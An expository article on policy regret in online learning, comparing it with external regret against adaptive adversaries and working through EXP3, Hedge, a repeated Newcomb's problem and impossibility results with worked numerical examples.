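# Policy Regret: Judging a Learner Against Adversaries That React to What It Does

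## What is regret in online learning, and when does an adversary count as adaptive?

Policy regret is a score for algorithms that make the same kind of decision many times in an environment that may react to what they do. It comes from online learning, the part of machine learning theory in which information arrives a piece at a time and the algorithm has to act before it has seen the rest. Because a bad enough environment can make any algorithm lose a lot, researchers in this field usually measure how much more an algorithm lost than some simple alternative would have, and they call the difference regret. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, gave the name policy regret to the version that accounts for how the environment would have reacted to the alternative. Newcomb's problem, an old puzzle about rational choice, also concerns what the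 world would have done had one acted differently, and the two literatures are closely related.

### The game

The standard model is a repeated game between a learner, which is the algorithm, and an adversary, which is whatever sets the losses. The adversary could be a stock market or a competing firm, and it need not be hostile. The game runs for $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the learner picks an action $X_t$ from a fixed set of $k$ actions, usually at random from a probability distribution that it updates between rounds. It then suffers a loss between 0 and 1 and gets some feedback. Some authors use rewards instead of losses, but the difference is only one of notation. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), for example, converts a reward $r$ into a loss $1-r$.

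Arora and colleagues have the adversary choose a sequence of loss functions $f_1,\dots,f_T$ before round 1, rather than decide what to do as play unfolds. The adversary can still react to the learner's earlier moves because each function takes the whole history of actions as its input, so the loss in round $t$ is $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$. With two actions, for example, $f_3$ is a table with eight entries, one for each way the first three rounds could go.

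Choosing every reply before the game starts does not restrict the adversary. A deterministic adversary's move in round $t$ follows from what it has seen, and the only new information it receives during the game is the learner's actions. It therefore has exactly one reply to each possible history, and *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) points out that an adversary with unlimited computing power can work out all of these replies in advance. Tossing coins during play amounts to picking one such set of replies at random beforehand, so a guarantee that holds against every set also holds against a randomized adversary.

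Randomness matters much more for the learner than for the adversary. The adversary may know the learner's algorithm in full, but, as *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) stresses, it must fix the losses of all $k$ actions for the round before the learner makes its random draw. In the notation above, past actions alone determine the $k$ losses that $f_t$ assigns in round $t$, and the draw determines which of them the learner incurs.

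A learner that never randomises loses this protection, as a simple construction in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) shows. The adversary can compute the learner's next action. If it is action 1, the adversary gives action 2 a loss of 0 and every other action a loss of 1. Otherwise, the adversary gives action 1 a loss of 0 and every other action a loss of 1. The learner therefore loses 1 in every round, for a total of $T$. In each round either action 1 or action 2 has a loss of 0, so always playing the better of the two would have given a total loss of at most $T/2$.

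### How much the adversary remembers

An adaptive adversary may use any loss functions of this form, so the loss in the current round can depend on anything the learner has done since the game began. The other types of adversary are special cases of this one.

The tightest restriction gives the oblivious adversary, whose loss depends on the current action and nothing earlier. Formally,

$$f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},x_t)=f_t(x'_1,\dots,x'_{t-1},x_t)$$

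for any two histories, and one can drop the history and write $\ell_t(x_t)$. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give the example of an investor who puts a small sum into one stock each day. Trades of that size do not move prices, so tomorrow's losses will be the same whatever the investor buys today.

Between the two extremes is the $m$-memory-bounded adversary, whose loss depends on the current action and the $m$ actions before it:

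$$f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)=f_t(x'_1,\dots,x'_{t-m-1},x_{t-m},\dots,x_t).$$

Suppose that the same investor now pays a fixed commission for each change of stock. The loss becomes $\ell_t(x_t)$ plus a charge whenever $x_t\neq x_{t-1}$, so the adversary has a memory of 1, even though the market still doesn't react to the investor. An adversary can also actually remember what the learner did. Suppose the owner of a filling station sets each morning's price after looking at the past seven days of prices at the station across the road. To a learner that sets prices for that second station, the owner is an adversary with $m=7$. If the owner also still reacts to a price war from years ago, no small $m$ is enough, and the general adaptive case is the right model.

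Setting $m=0$ gives the oblivious adversary, and letting $m$ grow without limit gives the fully adaptive one. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi remark that the distinction between oblivious and adaptive adversaries matters only if the learner randomises, because an adversary can simulate a deterministic learner and fix the same losses in advance. This holds if the score depends only on the losses the adversary sets in response to the learner's actual actions. If the score also depends on how the adversary would have responded to a different sequence of actions, the distinction matters for deterministic learners too.

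### External regret

The usual score is external regret. It compares the learner with the best single action $y$, played in every round:

$$\max_{y}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},X_t)-f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\Big)\right].$$

The alternative $y$ is the comparator, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the learner's random draws. Specialists call this quantity pseudo-regret because the maximum is taken outside the expectation. Picking the best $y$ separately for each run and then averaging gives a number at least as large.

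A small invented case, with an oblivious market and four trading days, shows the arithmetic.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of stock A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Loss of stock B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Learner's choice | A | A | B | A | |
| Learner's loss | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

The better fixed choice was stock A, which lost 1.8, so the learner's regret is 0.4. Someone with perfect foresight would have held B on the second day and A on the others, losing only 1.0, but external regret ignores that option because perfect foresight is too strict a standard. If two stocks each lose 0 or 1 on independent tosses of a fair coin, every learner loses half a unit a day on average, while someone with perfect foresight loses a quarter, and learning can't close that gap. A fixed choice is a low enough standard that a learner has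 some hope of matching it.

Both terms in the formula use the learner's own history, $X_1,\dots,X_{t-1}$. This makes no difference if the adversary is oblivious, and the second term is then the loss $y$ would have incurred. If the adversary is adaptive, the choice of history affects the comparison, and policy regret instead uses $y$'s own history in the second term.

The aim is sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average per round tends to zero. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the learner loses about 10 units more than the best fixed action over 100 rounds, or 0.1 a round, and about 1,000 units more over a million rounds, or 0.001 a round. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the average stays the same however long the learner plays. Even a learner with zero regret can have a large loss, if every action has a large loss.

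### What the learner gets to see

How fast regret can shrink depends partly on feedback. With full-information feedback, the learner finds out after each round what loss every action would have brought in that round. The stock investor gets this kind of feedback because the day's prices are public. With bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler choosing among several machines sees only the result of the one they play. A website that chooses which advertisement to show also gets bandit feedback, since it never finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one.

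Even with full information, the learner sees $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},x)$ for every current action $x$ only with the past actions it actually played. It does not see what its loss in round $t$ would have been if it had acted differently in earlier rounds.

### Hedge and EXP3

The best-known learner for full information is Hedge. It keeps a running total $L_i$ of the losses of each action $i$, whether or not it played that action, and in each round it chooses action $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\eta L_i}$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number. An action with higher total loss is therefore less likely to be chosen, but its probability never reaches zero. With two actions and $\eta=0.1$, if one action's total loss is 10 lower than the other's, Hedge chooses it with probability about 73 per cent. Against an oblivious adversary, Hedge guarantees regret of order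 $\sqrt{T}$, and no algorithm can improve on that order.

EXP3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation", applies the same rule under bandit feedback. The learner sees only one loss per round, so it has to estimate the running totals, using a method that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe. If the learner played action $i$, which it did with probability $p_i$, it records the loss divided by $p_i$ for that action and zero for every other action. For example, if an action has a loss of 0.5 and the learner plays it one time in ten, the learner records 5 when it plays the action and 0 otherwise, which averages out to 0.5. The estimates are therefore right on average for every action.

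The $\sqrt{T}$ comes out of a trade-off in the choice of $\eta$. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that with a constant learning rate the regret of EXP3 is at most

$$\frac{\eta\,kT}{2}+\frac{\ln k}{\eta}.$$

The first term comes from reacting too strongly to noisy estimates, and the second from reacting too slowly. Setting $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln k/(kT)}$ makes them equal, for a total of $\sqrt{2Tk\ln k}$. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 679, or 0.07 per round. A learner that does not know $T$ in advance can lower $\eta$ over time, which gives a slightly worse bound of $2\sqrt{Tk\ln k}$.

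No learner can do much better, because Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also prove that for any learner there are losses that force a regret of at least $\frac{1}{20}\sqrt{Tk}$. Their proof makes one action better than the rest by only about $\sqrt{k/T}$ per round. The learner tries at least one action no more than $T/k$ times, which is too few to reveal so small an advantage, and missing it for $T$ rounds adds up to a regret of about $\sqrt{Tk}$. According to the textbook *Online Learning* (2019), seeing one loss per round instead of the $k$ that Hedge sees increases regret by only a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. The book also shows that EXP3 does not need to set aside a share of rounds for purely random choices, although the version described in *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) does so.

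These bounds hold on average. In a single run EXP3 can do much worse, because dividing by a tiny $p_i$ produces very large estimates, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use a modified algorithm, EXP3.P, to get a bound that holds with high probability. The guarantee for EXP3 does not require an oblivious adversary. Arora and colleagues quote a bound of $\sqrt{7Tk\log k}$ on its external regret against any adaptive adversary, where both terms of the regret use the learner's own history.

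### Newcomb's problem

All these adversaries react to what the learner has already done. In Newcomb's problem someone has reacted beforehand to what the player is about to do. The physicist William Newcomb devised it and the philosopher Robert Nozick first wrote about it. Gardner (1974), in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed a short statement by Nozick in his *Scientific American* column. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has set out two boxes. The first holds 1,000 dollars. The second holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the second. If the being predicted that the player would take only the second box, it put the million in, and if it predicted that the player would take both, it left the second box empty. The player knows all this, and the prediction is already in the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's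 *Causal Decision Theory* calls taking only the second box one-boxing and taking both two-boxing. The payoffs, in dollars, are:

| | Being predicted one-boxing | Being predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player one-boxes | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Player two-boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays 1,000 dollars more. Yet if the being is nearly always right, one-boxers nearly always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Theories of rational choice differ on which of these facts should decide the choice. The magazine's readers were also divided. Of the first 148 who wrote in to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing. In Nozick's statement of the problem, the being also leaves the second box empty if it predicts that the player will let a random event decide. People often omit this clause, but it matters for learners that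 randomise, such as Hedge and EXP3.

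## What does policy regret compare that external regret does not?

Policy regret compares the learner's loss with the loss of a fixed action played from the first round onwards, with the adversary reacting to that action all the way through. Arora and colleagues define it as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right]-\min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

Policy regret and external regret include the learner's own loss in the same form. They differ only in the loss they assign to the comparator $y$ in each round.

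| | History the adversary reacts to | Comparator's loss in round $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| External regret | What the learner played | $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)$ |
| Policy regret | $y$ in every earlier round | $f_t(y,\dots,y)$ |

Suppose the learner has played A and then B, and the comparator is A. For the comparator's loss in round 3, external regret uses the loss that the adversary assigns to the sequence A, B, A, while policy regret uses the loss for A, A, A. In external regret, the learner's random draws affect the comparator's total, so that total is inside the expectation. In policy regret, the comparator's total is the same number whatever the learner plays.

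Policy regret and external regret are equal against an oblivious adversary, because both entries in the table reduce to $\ell_t(y)$. The investor in the four-day example, who held stocks A, A, B and A, has a regret of 0.4 under either definition.

A commission is enough to make policy regret and external regret differ. If the investor pays 0.1 for each change of stock, the two changes raise the investor's loss from 2.2 to 2.4. Holding stock A throughout would have incurred no commission and a loss of 1.8, so the policy regret is 0.6. The external regret is only 0.5, because its formula keeps the investor's real history. The investor held B on day 3, so the comparator is charged 0.1 for switching to A on day 4, even though someone who had always held A would not have switched.

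Other scores fall between external regret and policy regret. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) replace only the learner's most recent actions with $y$ and keep the earlier ones. Replacing just the current action gives external regret, and replacing the whole history gives policy regret. If the adversary remembers nothing from before the replaced actions, the score already equals policy regret.

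Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out that Merhav and colleagues defined policy regret in the same way in 2002, in work on loss functions with memory, before it had that name. According to Arora and colleagues, that earlier work did not explain what was wrong with the standard definition of regret.

### A learner that secretly plays something else

Arora and colleagues' own objection is that they see no clear reason to use the comparator's total in external regret as a baseline, because it describes something no learner can do. In that sum, the adversary sees the learner play $X_1,X_2,\dots$ and reacts to those actions, while the learner secretly plays $y$. A learner that had really played $y$ throughout would have lost $\sum_t f_t(y,\dots,y)$.

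An algorithm can also lower its external regret by increasing its comparators' losses instead of reducing its own. Arora and colleagues imagine an adversary that gives every action a loss of 1 in the round after the algorithm plays one particular action. An algorithm that finds this action and keeps playing it is, in their words, "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Its regret stops growing because all its comparators lose at the same rate as it does.

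Suppose the learner's station in the two filling stations example can either cut its price or hold it each day. After a cut, the rival retaliates and the learner loses 1 the next day at either price. After a day without a cut, the learner loses 0 at either price. A station that cuts its price on each of 100 days loses 99. The comparator "never cut", evaluated on that same history of price cuts, also loses 99, so the external regret is 0. If the station had never cut its price, it would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is 99.

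An algorithm that minimises external regret can still behave this badly, because both prices have the same loss on any given day and so every way of playing has an external regret of 0. Hedge's two running totals would rise together, so it would keep choosing each price half the time and lose about 0.5 a day for as long as the game lasted.

### What EXP3's guarantee covers

EXP3's guarantee against adaptive adversaries does not rule out failures of this kind, because it covers only external regret. The algorithm's designers, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1995), proved their bounds for adversaries that react to past play in *Gambling in a rigged casino*. But they called their definition of regret "a bit strange" in that setting, because the adversary would have chosen different rewards if the learner had taken another action throughout.

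The reason lies in how EXP3 estimates the rewards of actions it did not take. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) shows that these estimates are right on average, given the learner's earlier choices. Against an adaptive adversary, the estimate for action $j$ therefore tracks the reward that the adversary set in response to those choices. EXP3's running total for $j$ estimates what $j would have earned if the learner had switched to it in one round at a time, without changing the earlier choices. No part of the algorithm estimates what $j$ would have earned if the learner had also played it in every earlier round.

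The 2002 paper states its main theorems for rewards fixed in advance. It leaves the reader the "easy but lengthy" task of checking that they also hold when the adversary sees the learner's past draws. For games, it defines a player's regret for an action as the average loss from not playing that action, with the other players' choices held fixed. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues warn that results of this kind are easy to misunderstand. For any algorithm, some adaptive adversary forces policy regret proportional to $T$, even if the algorithm's external regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ against every adaptive adversary.

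In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, external regret is useful even against opponents that react. Every such game with finitely many actions has a value $v$, the highest average payoff per round that the player can guarantee by randomising in the right proportions. This mixture of actions would have earned at least $v$ on average against whatever move the opponent made in each round. Over the $T$ rounds played, it would therefore have earned at least $vT$ on average in total, and the best single action does at least as well as the mixture. A player with low external regret must then earn nearly $v$ per round. Auer and colleagues prove this for a player that knows only its number of actions $k$ and the range of the payoffs, with a shortfall per round that shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$. The argument does not depend on how the opponent would have reacted if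 the player had played differently.

In other games, the payoff a player can guarantee may be far below what is available. De Farias and Megiddo illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the game repeats and the opponent plays Tit-for-Tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. Constant defection is the best response to any fixed sequence of opponent's moves, so a learner that minimises external regret learns to defect. Tit-for-Tat then defects in return, and the learner ends up with the payoff for mutual defection, which it could have guaranteed without learning anything. De Farias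 and Megiddo remark that the learner would very much regret this if it later learned what the opponent had been playing.

### Newcomb's problem with a one-round memory

Newcomb's problem becomes a game of this kind if the player faces it repeatedly and the predictor bases each prediction on the player's last choice. The following version and its figures are invented. The game lasts 1,000 rounds. Before each round, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if the player one-boxed in the previous round, and leaves it empty if the player two-boxed. In round 1 the box is full. The predictor is crude because it remembers only one round and, unlike Nozick's being, ignores the choice the player is about to make. The four possible payoffs rank in the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with one-boxing as cooperation, and the predictor in effect plays Tit-for-Tat.

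A player who one-boxes in all 1,000 rounds finds the box full every time and earns \$1,000 million. External regret compares this total with what two-boxing would earn if the box were still full in every round. That would be \$1,001,000 per round, or \$1,001 million in all, so the external regret is \$1 million. Policy regret compares the same total with what two-boxing would earn once the predictor reacts to it. A player who always two-boxes collects \$1,001,000 in round 1 and \$1,000 in each of the other 999 rounds, for a total of \$2 million. Constant one-boxing is therefore the best fixed action, and its policy regret is 0.

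By contrast, a player who always two-boxes has no external regret but a large policy regret. The box is full only in round 1 of this player's history, so one-boxing against that history would have earned \$1 million, less than the player's \$2 million. Always one-boxing would have earned \$1,000 million, so the policy regret is \$998 million.

| Player's choices over 1,000 rounds | Earnings (\$ million) | External regret (\$ million) | Policy regret (\$ million) |
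|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternate, beginning with one-boxing | 501.5 | 0.5 | 498.5 |
| Always two-box | 2 | 0 | 998 |
| One-box 999 times, then two-box | 1,000.001 | 0.999 | −0.001 |

External regret compares the constant one-boxer's earnings with \$1,001 million, a total that no way of playing can earn. To earn it, the player would have to two-box in every round while the predictor kept seeing one-boxing. Arora and colleagues object to this kind of secret play, and here it accounts for all of the one-boxer's external regret.

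The player who always two-boxes could not discover its policy regret from its own records, even with full-information feedback. The records would show 999 rounds in which the box was empty and one-boxing would have earned nothing. From these, the player could correctly calculate that its external regret was 0. To learn that the box is filled after one-boxing, it would have to one-box at least once and see what happened in the next round.

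A simple rule gives each kind of regret for any sequence of choices. Whatever the box contains, two-boxing pays \$1,000 more than one-boxing in the current round, so the external regret is \$1,000 for each round in which the player one-boxed. Compared with constant one-boxing, each round of two-boxing before the last gains \$1,000 at once but loses \$1 million in the next round, a net loss of \$999,000. Two-boxing in the last round gains \$1,000 and loses nothing, because no round follows. The policy regret is therefore \$999,000 for each round of two-boxing before the last, minus \$1,000 if the player two-boxes in the last round.

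Since the player either one-boxes or two-boxes in every round, the two kinds of regret can't both be sublinear. If external regret is sublinear, the player one-boxes in a vanishing share of rounds, and policy regret grows by nearly \$999,000 a round. If policy regret is sublinear, the player two-boxes in a vanishing share of rounds, and external regret grows by nearly \$1,000 a round. Randomising doesn't change this, because the same calculation applies to the expected number of rounds of each type.

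This conflict concerns how regret grows in long games, and it need not constrain any particular algorithm over 1,000 rounds. With two actions and payoffs of up to \$1,001,000, the bound of $\sqrt{7Tk\log k}$ on EXP3's external regret comes to about \$99 million for 1,000 rounds. External regret in this game cannot exceed \$1 million over the same period, so even constant one-boxing would satisfy the guarantee. The bound excludes constant one-boxing only after nearly ten million rounds, when it falls below \$1,000 a round. But EXP3's estimates favour two-boxing from the start, because the million that a round of one-boxing produces arrives a round later, and EXP3 credits it to whichever action it takes then.

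### A theorem on incompatibility

A learner with low policy regret can still have high external regret, even though policy regret looks like the more demanding of the two scores. Arora and colleagues prove this in the 2018 paper by constructing an adversary with a short memory against which any sequence of actions with sublinear regret of either kind has linear regret of the other.

In the simplest case, the adversary looks at the player's last two actions. The player chooses action 1 or 0 and receives a utility, so higher numbers are better.

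| Player's last two actions | Utility of playing 1 | Utility of playing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

Always playing 1 earns 1/2 a round after the first two rounds. Playing 0 after two 1s earns an extra 1/2 in that round, but the player earns nothing in the next two rounds, and so loses 1 to gain 1/2. Always playing 0 earns nothing.

Suppose first that the player's policy regret is sublinear. It must then earn nearly as much as it would by always playing 1. Each 0 lowers its total reward by at least 1/2, apart from effects at the very end of the game, so the player can choose 0 only in a vanishing share of rounds. In almost every round it therefore plays 1 after two 1s. Given that history, action 0 would have earned 1 instead of 1/2, so the external regret is close to $T/2$.

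Suppose the external regret is sublinear. External regret against action 0 rises by 1/2 each time the player plays 1 after two 1s, and does not change otherwise, so the player must almost never play 1 three times in a row. It can still get a utility of 1 by playing 0 after two 1s, but it must then play two more 1s before it can do so again. It therefore gets utility in at most about one round in three, for a total of at most about $T/3$. Always playing 1 gives $T/2$, so the policy regret is at least about $T/6$.

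This last figure is smaller than the paper's. Arora and colleagues argue that a player with sublinear external regret earns almost nothing, which would make the policy regret about $T/2$. The repeating sequence 1, 1, 0 is a counterexample, since it has an external regret of 0 but earns $T/3$, which makes its policy regret $T/6$. The theorem still holds, because $T/6$ is linear in $T$.

The theorem also depends on the rule that only runs of 1s can lead to a payoff. That rule comes from the paper's appendix, and the payoffs above follow it. The main text describes a more symmetrical rule, under which the theorem would fail. After two equal actions of either kind, the player gets 1/2 for repeating the action and 1 for changing it. A player could then repeat the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1 and earn 2 every four rounds, as much as either constant action would earn if played throughout. Measured against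 the player's own history, each constant action would earn only 1.5 every four rounds, so neither kind of regret would be positive in the long run.

The theorem establishes that such adversaries exist, but not that they are common. Against an oblivious adversary, the two scores are the same, so they cannot conflict. The 2018 paper also finds that both can be low in games between self-interested players who use suitable learning algorithms. When the scores do conflict, it is fairly plain that low policy regret is preferable, because the player who has it ends up with more utility in this game, as in the repeated Newcomb problem.

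### Negative regret and the choice of comparators

The player in the last row of the Newcomb table one-boxes 999 times and then two-boxes. Its policy regret is −\$1,000, which means that it did better than every comparator. It can do so because every comparator repeats a single action, while the best strategy in this game switches actions in the last round. The final prediction depends on round 999 and no prediction depends on round 1,000, so two-boxing in the last round adds \$1,000 without lowering any other payoff.

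The gap is trivial here, but in other games every constant action can do badly. Suppose an adversary assigns a loss of 1 whenever the player repeats its previous action and 0 otherwise. Over 1,000 rounds, each constant action loses 999, while a player who alternates between two actions loses nothing. A player who chooses between them by coin toss each round loses about 500. Its policy regret is about −500, which looks excellent, although it lost about 500 more than it had to. Low policy regret is therefore weak evidence of good play when the comparators are poor.

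Arora and colleagues allow for this by defining policy regret relative to any chosen set of action sequences. The simplest set contains only constant sequences, and they also consider sequences that change action a limited number of times. If the set includes sequences with one change, the comparators in the Newcomb game include "one-box 999 times, then two-box". The constant one-boxer then has a policy regret of \$1,000, and the player who switches at the end has a policy regret of 0. If the set included every possible sequence, regret could never be negative, but the learner would again be judged against perfect foresight, which is too strict a standard even when the adversary is oblivious.

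A comparator can also be a modified version of the learner's own play. Arora and colleagues define a form of policy regret that makes one substitution throughout, such as one-boxing wherever the learner two-boxed, and lets the adversary react to the altered sequence. de Farias and Megiddo go further and compare the learner with "experts", which are rules for choosing an action based on everything that has happened so far. One such expert is the rule "do the opposite of last time". In the game that punishes repetition, the coin-tosser's regret against this rule would be about 500.

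## Why can no learner guarantee low policy regret against every adversary?

Some adversaries base every later loss on the learner's first action, which the learner has to choose before it has seen anything. Arora and colleagues use such an adversary to prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret, even when it is compared only with playing a single fixed action in every round.

### The proof

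Take any learner with $k\ge 2$ actions. It has no feedback before round 1, so the adversary can work out the probability distribution of the learner's first action in advance. Let $y$ be the most likely first action and $p$ its probability. The $k$ probabilities add up to 1, so $p\ge 1/k$.

The adversary assigns every action a loss of 0 in round 1. From round 2 onwards, it assigns every action a loss of 1 if the learner's first action $x_1$ was $y$, and a loss of 0 otherwise. Each loss function after the first therefore depends only on $x_1$.

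With probability $p$ the learner begins with $y$ and loses 1 in each of the remaining $T-1$ rounds, whatever it does. Otherwise it loses nothing, so its expected loss is $p(T-1)$. A player who repeated any other action from the start would lose 0, so the policy regret is also $p(T-1)$, which is at least $(T-1)/k$. (Arora and colleagues write $pT$, which overlooks that the learner loses nothing in the first round but grows in the same way.) With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the policy regret is at least 999.9, or about 0.1 per round, and this average does not fall as the game gets longer.

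Given any history, all $k$ actions have the same loss in each round, so every learner has zero external regret, as in the filling station example. EXP3's guarantee on external regret therefore holds here too, but it does not limit policy regret.

This adversary punishes only one of the $k$ possible first actions. A harsher one could punish every first action except the one the learner is least likely to choose, which has a probability of at most $1/k$. The learner's expected loss would then be at least $(1-1/k)(T-1)$, while a player who always chose the unpunished action would lose nothing. With 10 actions, that is a policy regret of about 0.9 per round.

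### Why a better learner would not help

Randomising is the usual defence against an adversary that knows the algorithm, and it reduces the damage a little. A learner with a fixed first action has $p=1$ and loses in every round after the first. Drawing the first action uniformly from the $k$ actions lowers $p$ to $1/k$, the minimum for any distribution.

More feedback doesn't help because it comes too late. After round 2, a learner with full information knows whether every action now has a loss of 1 or every action now has a loss of 0, but it can't reduce its loss in either case. Even if the adversary revealed all its loss functions at the end of round 1, the learner could do no better. More computing power doesn't help either, because the learner has no information to use in round 1, and its choices after that don't affect its loss.

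Hiding the algorithm from the adversary doesn't help either, because a single randomised adversary defeats every learner. Suppose the adversary picks the spared action uniformly at random before the game. Any learner's first action misses the spared action with probability $1-1/k$, so the learner's expected policy regret is $(1-1/k)(T-1)$.

An adversary of this kind is trivial to play against if the learner knows which action it spares, but the learner has no reason to expect one such adversary rather than another. The economists Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2009) make the general version of this point in *Decision Making in Uncertain and Changing Environments*. They say that finding the best strategy is impossible without prior beliefs about the environment, and they regard adding such beliefs as equivalent to adding structure to the environment.

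### An adversary that imitates EXP3

Arora and colleagues also describe an adversary aimed at one particular algorithm, EXP3. EXP3's probabilities depend only on its past actions and losses, so an adversary that knows the algorithm can calculate them before each round. It then sets the loss of each action $j$ in round $t$ to $p_{j,t}$, the probability that EXP3 will play $j$ in that round. Arora and colleagues say they can prove that these probabilities converge to uniform and that EXP3's loss grows linearly, while playing any one action in every round gives sublinear loss. They omit the proof, but the linear policy regret is easy to check for the version of EXP3 described earlier.

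In round $t$, EXP3 plays action $j$ with probability $p_{j,t}$ and then loses $p_{j,t}$, so its expected loss is $\sum_j p_{j,t}^2$. This sum is at least $1/k$ because the $k$ probabilities add up to 1. EXP3's expected loss over $T$ rounds is therefore at least $T/k$.

Now suppose that a player repeats action 1 in every round. The adversary goes on calculating what EXP3 would do next if it had this history. EXP3 divides each observed loss by the probability of the action, and here the two numbers are equal, so every round adds exactly 1 to the running total for action 1. The other totals stay at 0. After $n$ rounds the adversary concludes that EXP3 would play action 1 with probability

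$$\frac{e^{-\eta n}}{e^{-\eta n}+k-1},$$

and this is what the player loses next. The losses shrink towards zero and add up to about $\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{k}{k-1}$, which is of order $\sqrt{T}$ for the usual choice of $\eta$. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the constant player loses about 16 in total and EXP3 loses at least 1,000.

EXP3 does badly because it moves away from the actions it has played most, when it would do better to keep playing one of them. Its external regret is still low. Given the actions it actually played, every action has a loss of about 0.1 in each round, so no fixed action looks much better than the ones it chose.

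A learner can have linear policy regret even against an adversary that would have let it recover at any time. In this game, if EXP3 had played all ten actions equally often for 5,000 rounds and then settled on one, it would have lost only about 16 more in the remaining 5,000. Any learner that repeats one action for long enough does well against this adversary, though, so it doesn't cause high policy regret for every learner.

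### Mistakes that a learner cannot undo

The general theorem depends on a mistake that is permanent and that the learner makes before it has the information to avoid it. If the adversary punished the wrong first action for only 100 rounds, the policy regret would be at most 100, however long the game. If the learner had a warning before it committed itself, it could avoid the mistake. Extra rounds without information would not help. For example, if the adversary waits until round 101 and then bases later losses on whichever action the learner has played most often, but every action has zero loss in the first 100 rounds, the learner learns nothing from those rounds about which action to favor.

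One remedy is therefore to assume that the environment lets the learner recover from its mistakes. According to Arora and colleagues, Ryabko and Hutter showed in 2008 that environments allowing rapid recovery are asymptotically learnable. Those environments are stochastic rather than adversarial, the algorithm is intractable, and the analysis gives no rate for a game of finite length. Arora and colleagues add that bounding the adversary's memory serves broadly the same purpose.

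De Farias and Megiddo's 2006 work relies on a related assumption, which Arora and colleagues describe as the assumption that a learner can estimate the true value of any constant action at any point in the game by repeating it for long enough. The adversary in the theorem violates this assumption. A learner that starts with $y$ and then repeats a different action forever sees only losses of 1, although the true value of that action, played from the start, is a loss of 0.

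### Is the adversary too contrived to matter?

The theorem is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show how common such adversaries are. Real markets and rivals may never react forever to one arbitrary first move while ignoring everything that came after it.

But ordinary opponents can also make consequences permanent. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, point out that an early deviation can change the opponents' play well beyond $m$ rounds, even when every player's strategy has a finite memory, because the opponents also remember their own moves. Consider a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent who remembers only the previous round. It cooperates in the first round and afterwards cooperates only if both players cooperated in the round before. If the learner defects once, the opponent defects in the next round and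 then keeps defecting forever, because it always sees its own defection in the round before. The learner's loss, written as a function of its own actions alone, therefore depends on the whole history, so this opponent is not an $m$-memory-bounded adversary for any $m$.

The objection has more force here because a learner can still do well against this opponent by cooperating from the start. The proof needs an adversary for every possible first action, including the sensible ones. In the repeated Newcomb game, suppose the predictor fills the second box in every later round if the player one-boxed in round 1, and otherwise leaves it empty from then on. Over 1,000 rounds, a player who opens by two-boxing can earn at most \$2 million, while constant one-boxing earns \$1,000 million. Most people would guess that they should open by one-boxing. An adversary that defeats that guess has to fill the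 box only for players who opened by two-boxing, which would be a much stranger predictor to meet.

The number of actions and the range of losses give an algorithm no basis for choosing between these two predictors. The theorem rules out guarantees for algorithms that have only this information. It does not show that someone who knows roughly what kind of adversary they face should expect high policy regret.

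### Related impossibility results

Economists reached a similar conclusion about repeated games at about the same time. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2010) also objected that ordinary regret ignores the opponents' reactions, and added that a regret amended to account for them is "not very useful either", because no strategy is sure to reduce it. The published version, *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games* (Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, 2012), states that one "slightly responsive" player is enough to make the goal impossible. Liu and colleagues describe this as a result about external regret, but it cannot hold for external regret as defined here, because EXP3 keeps that regret sublinear against every adaptive adversary. The result makes sense if it concerns the amended regret.

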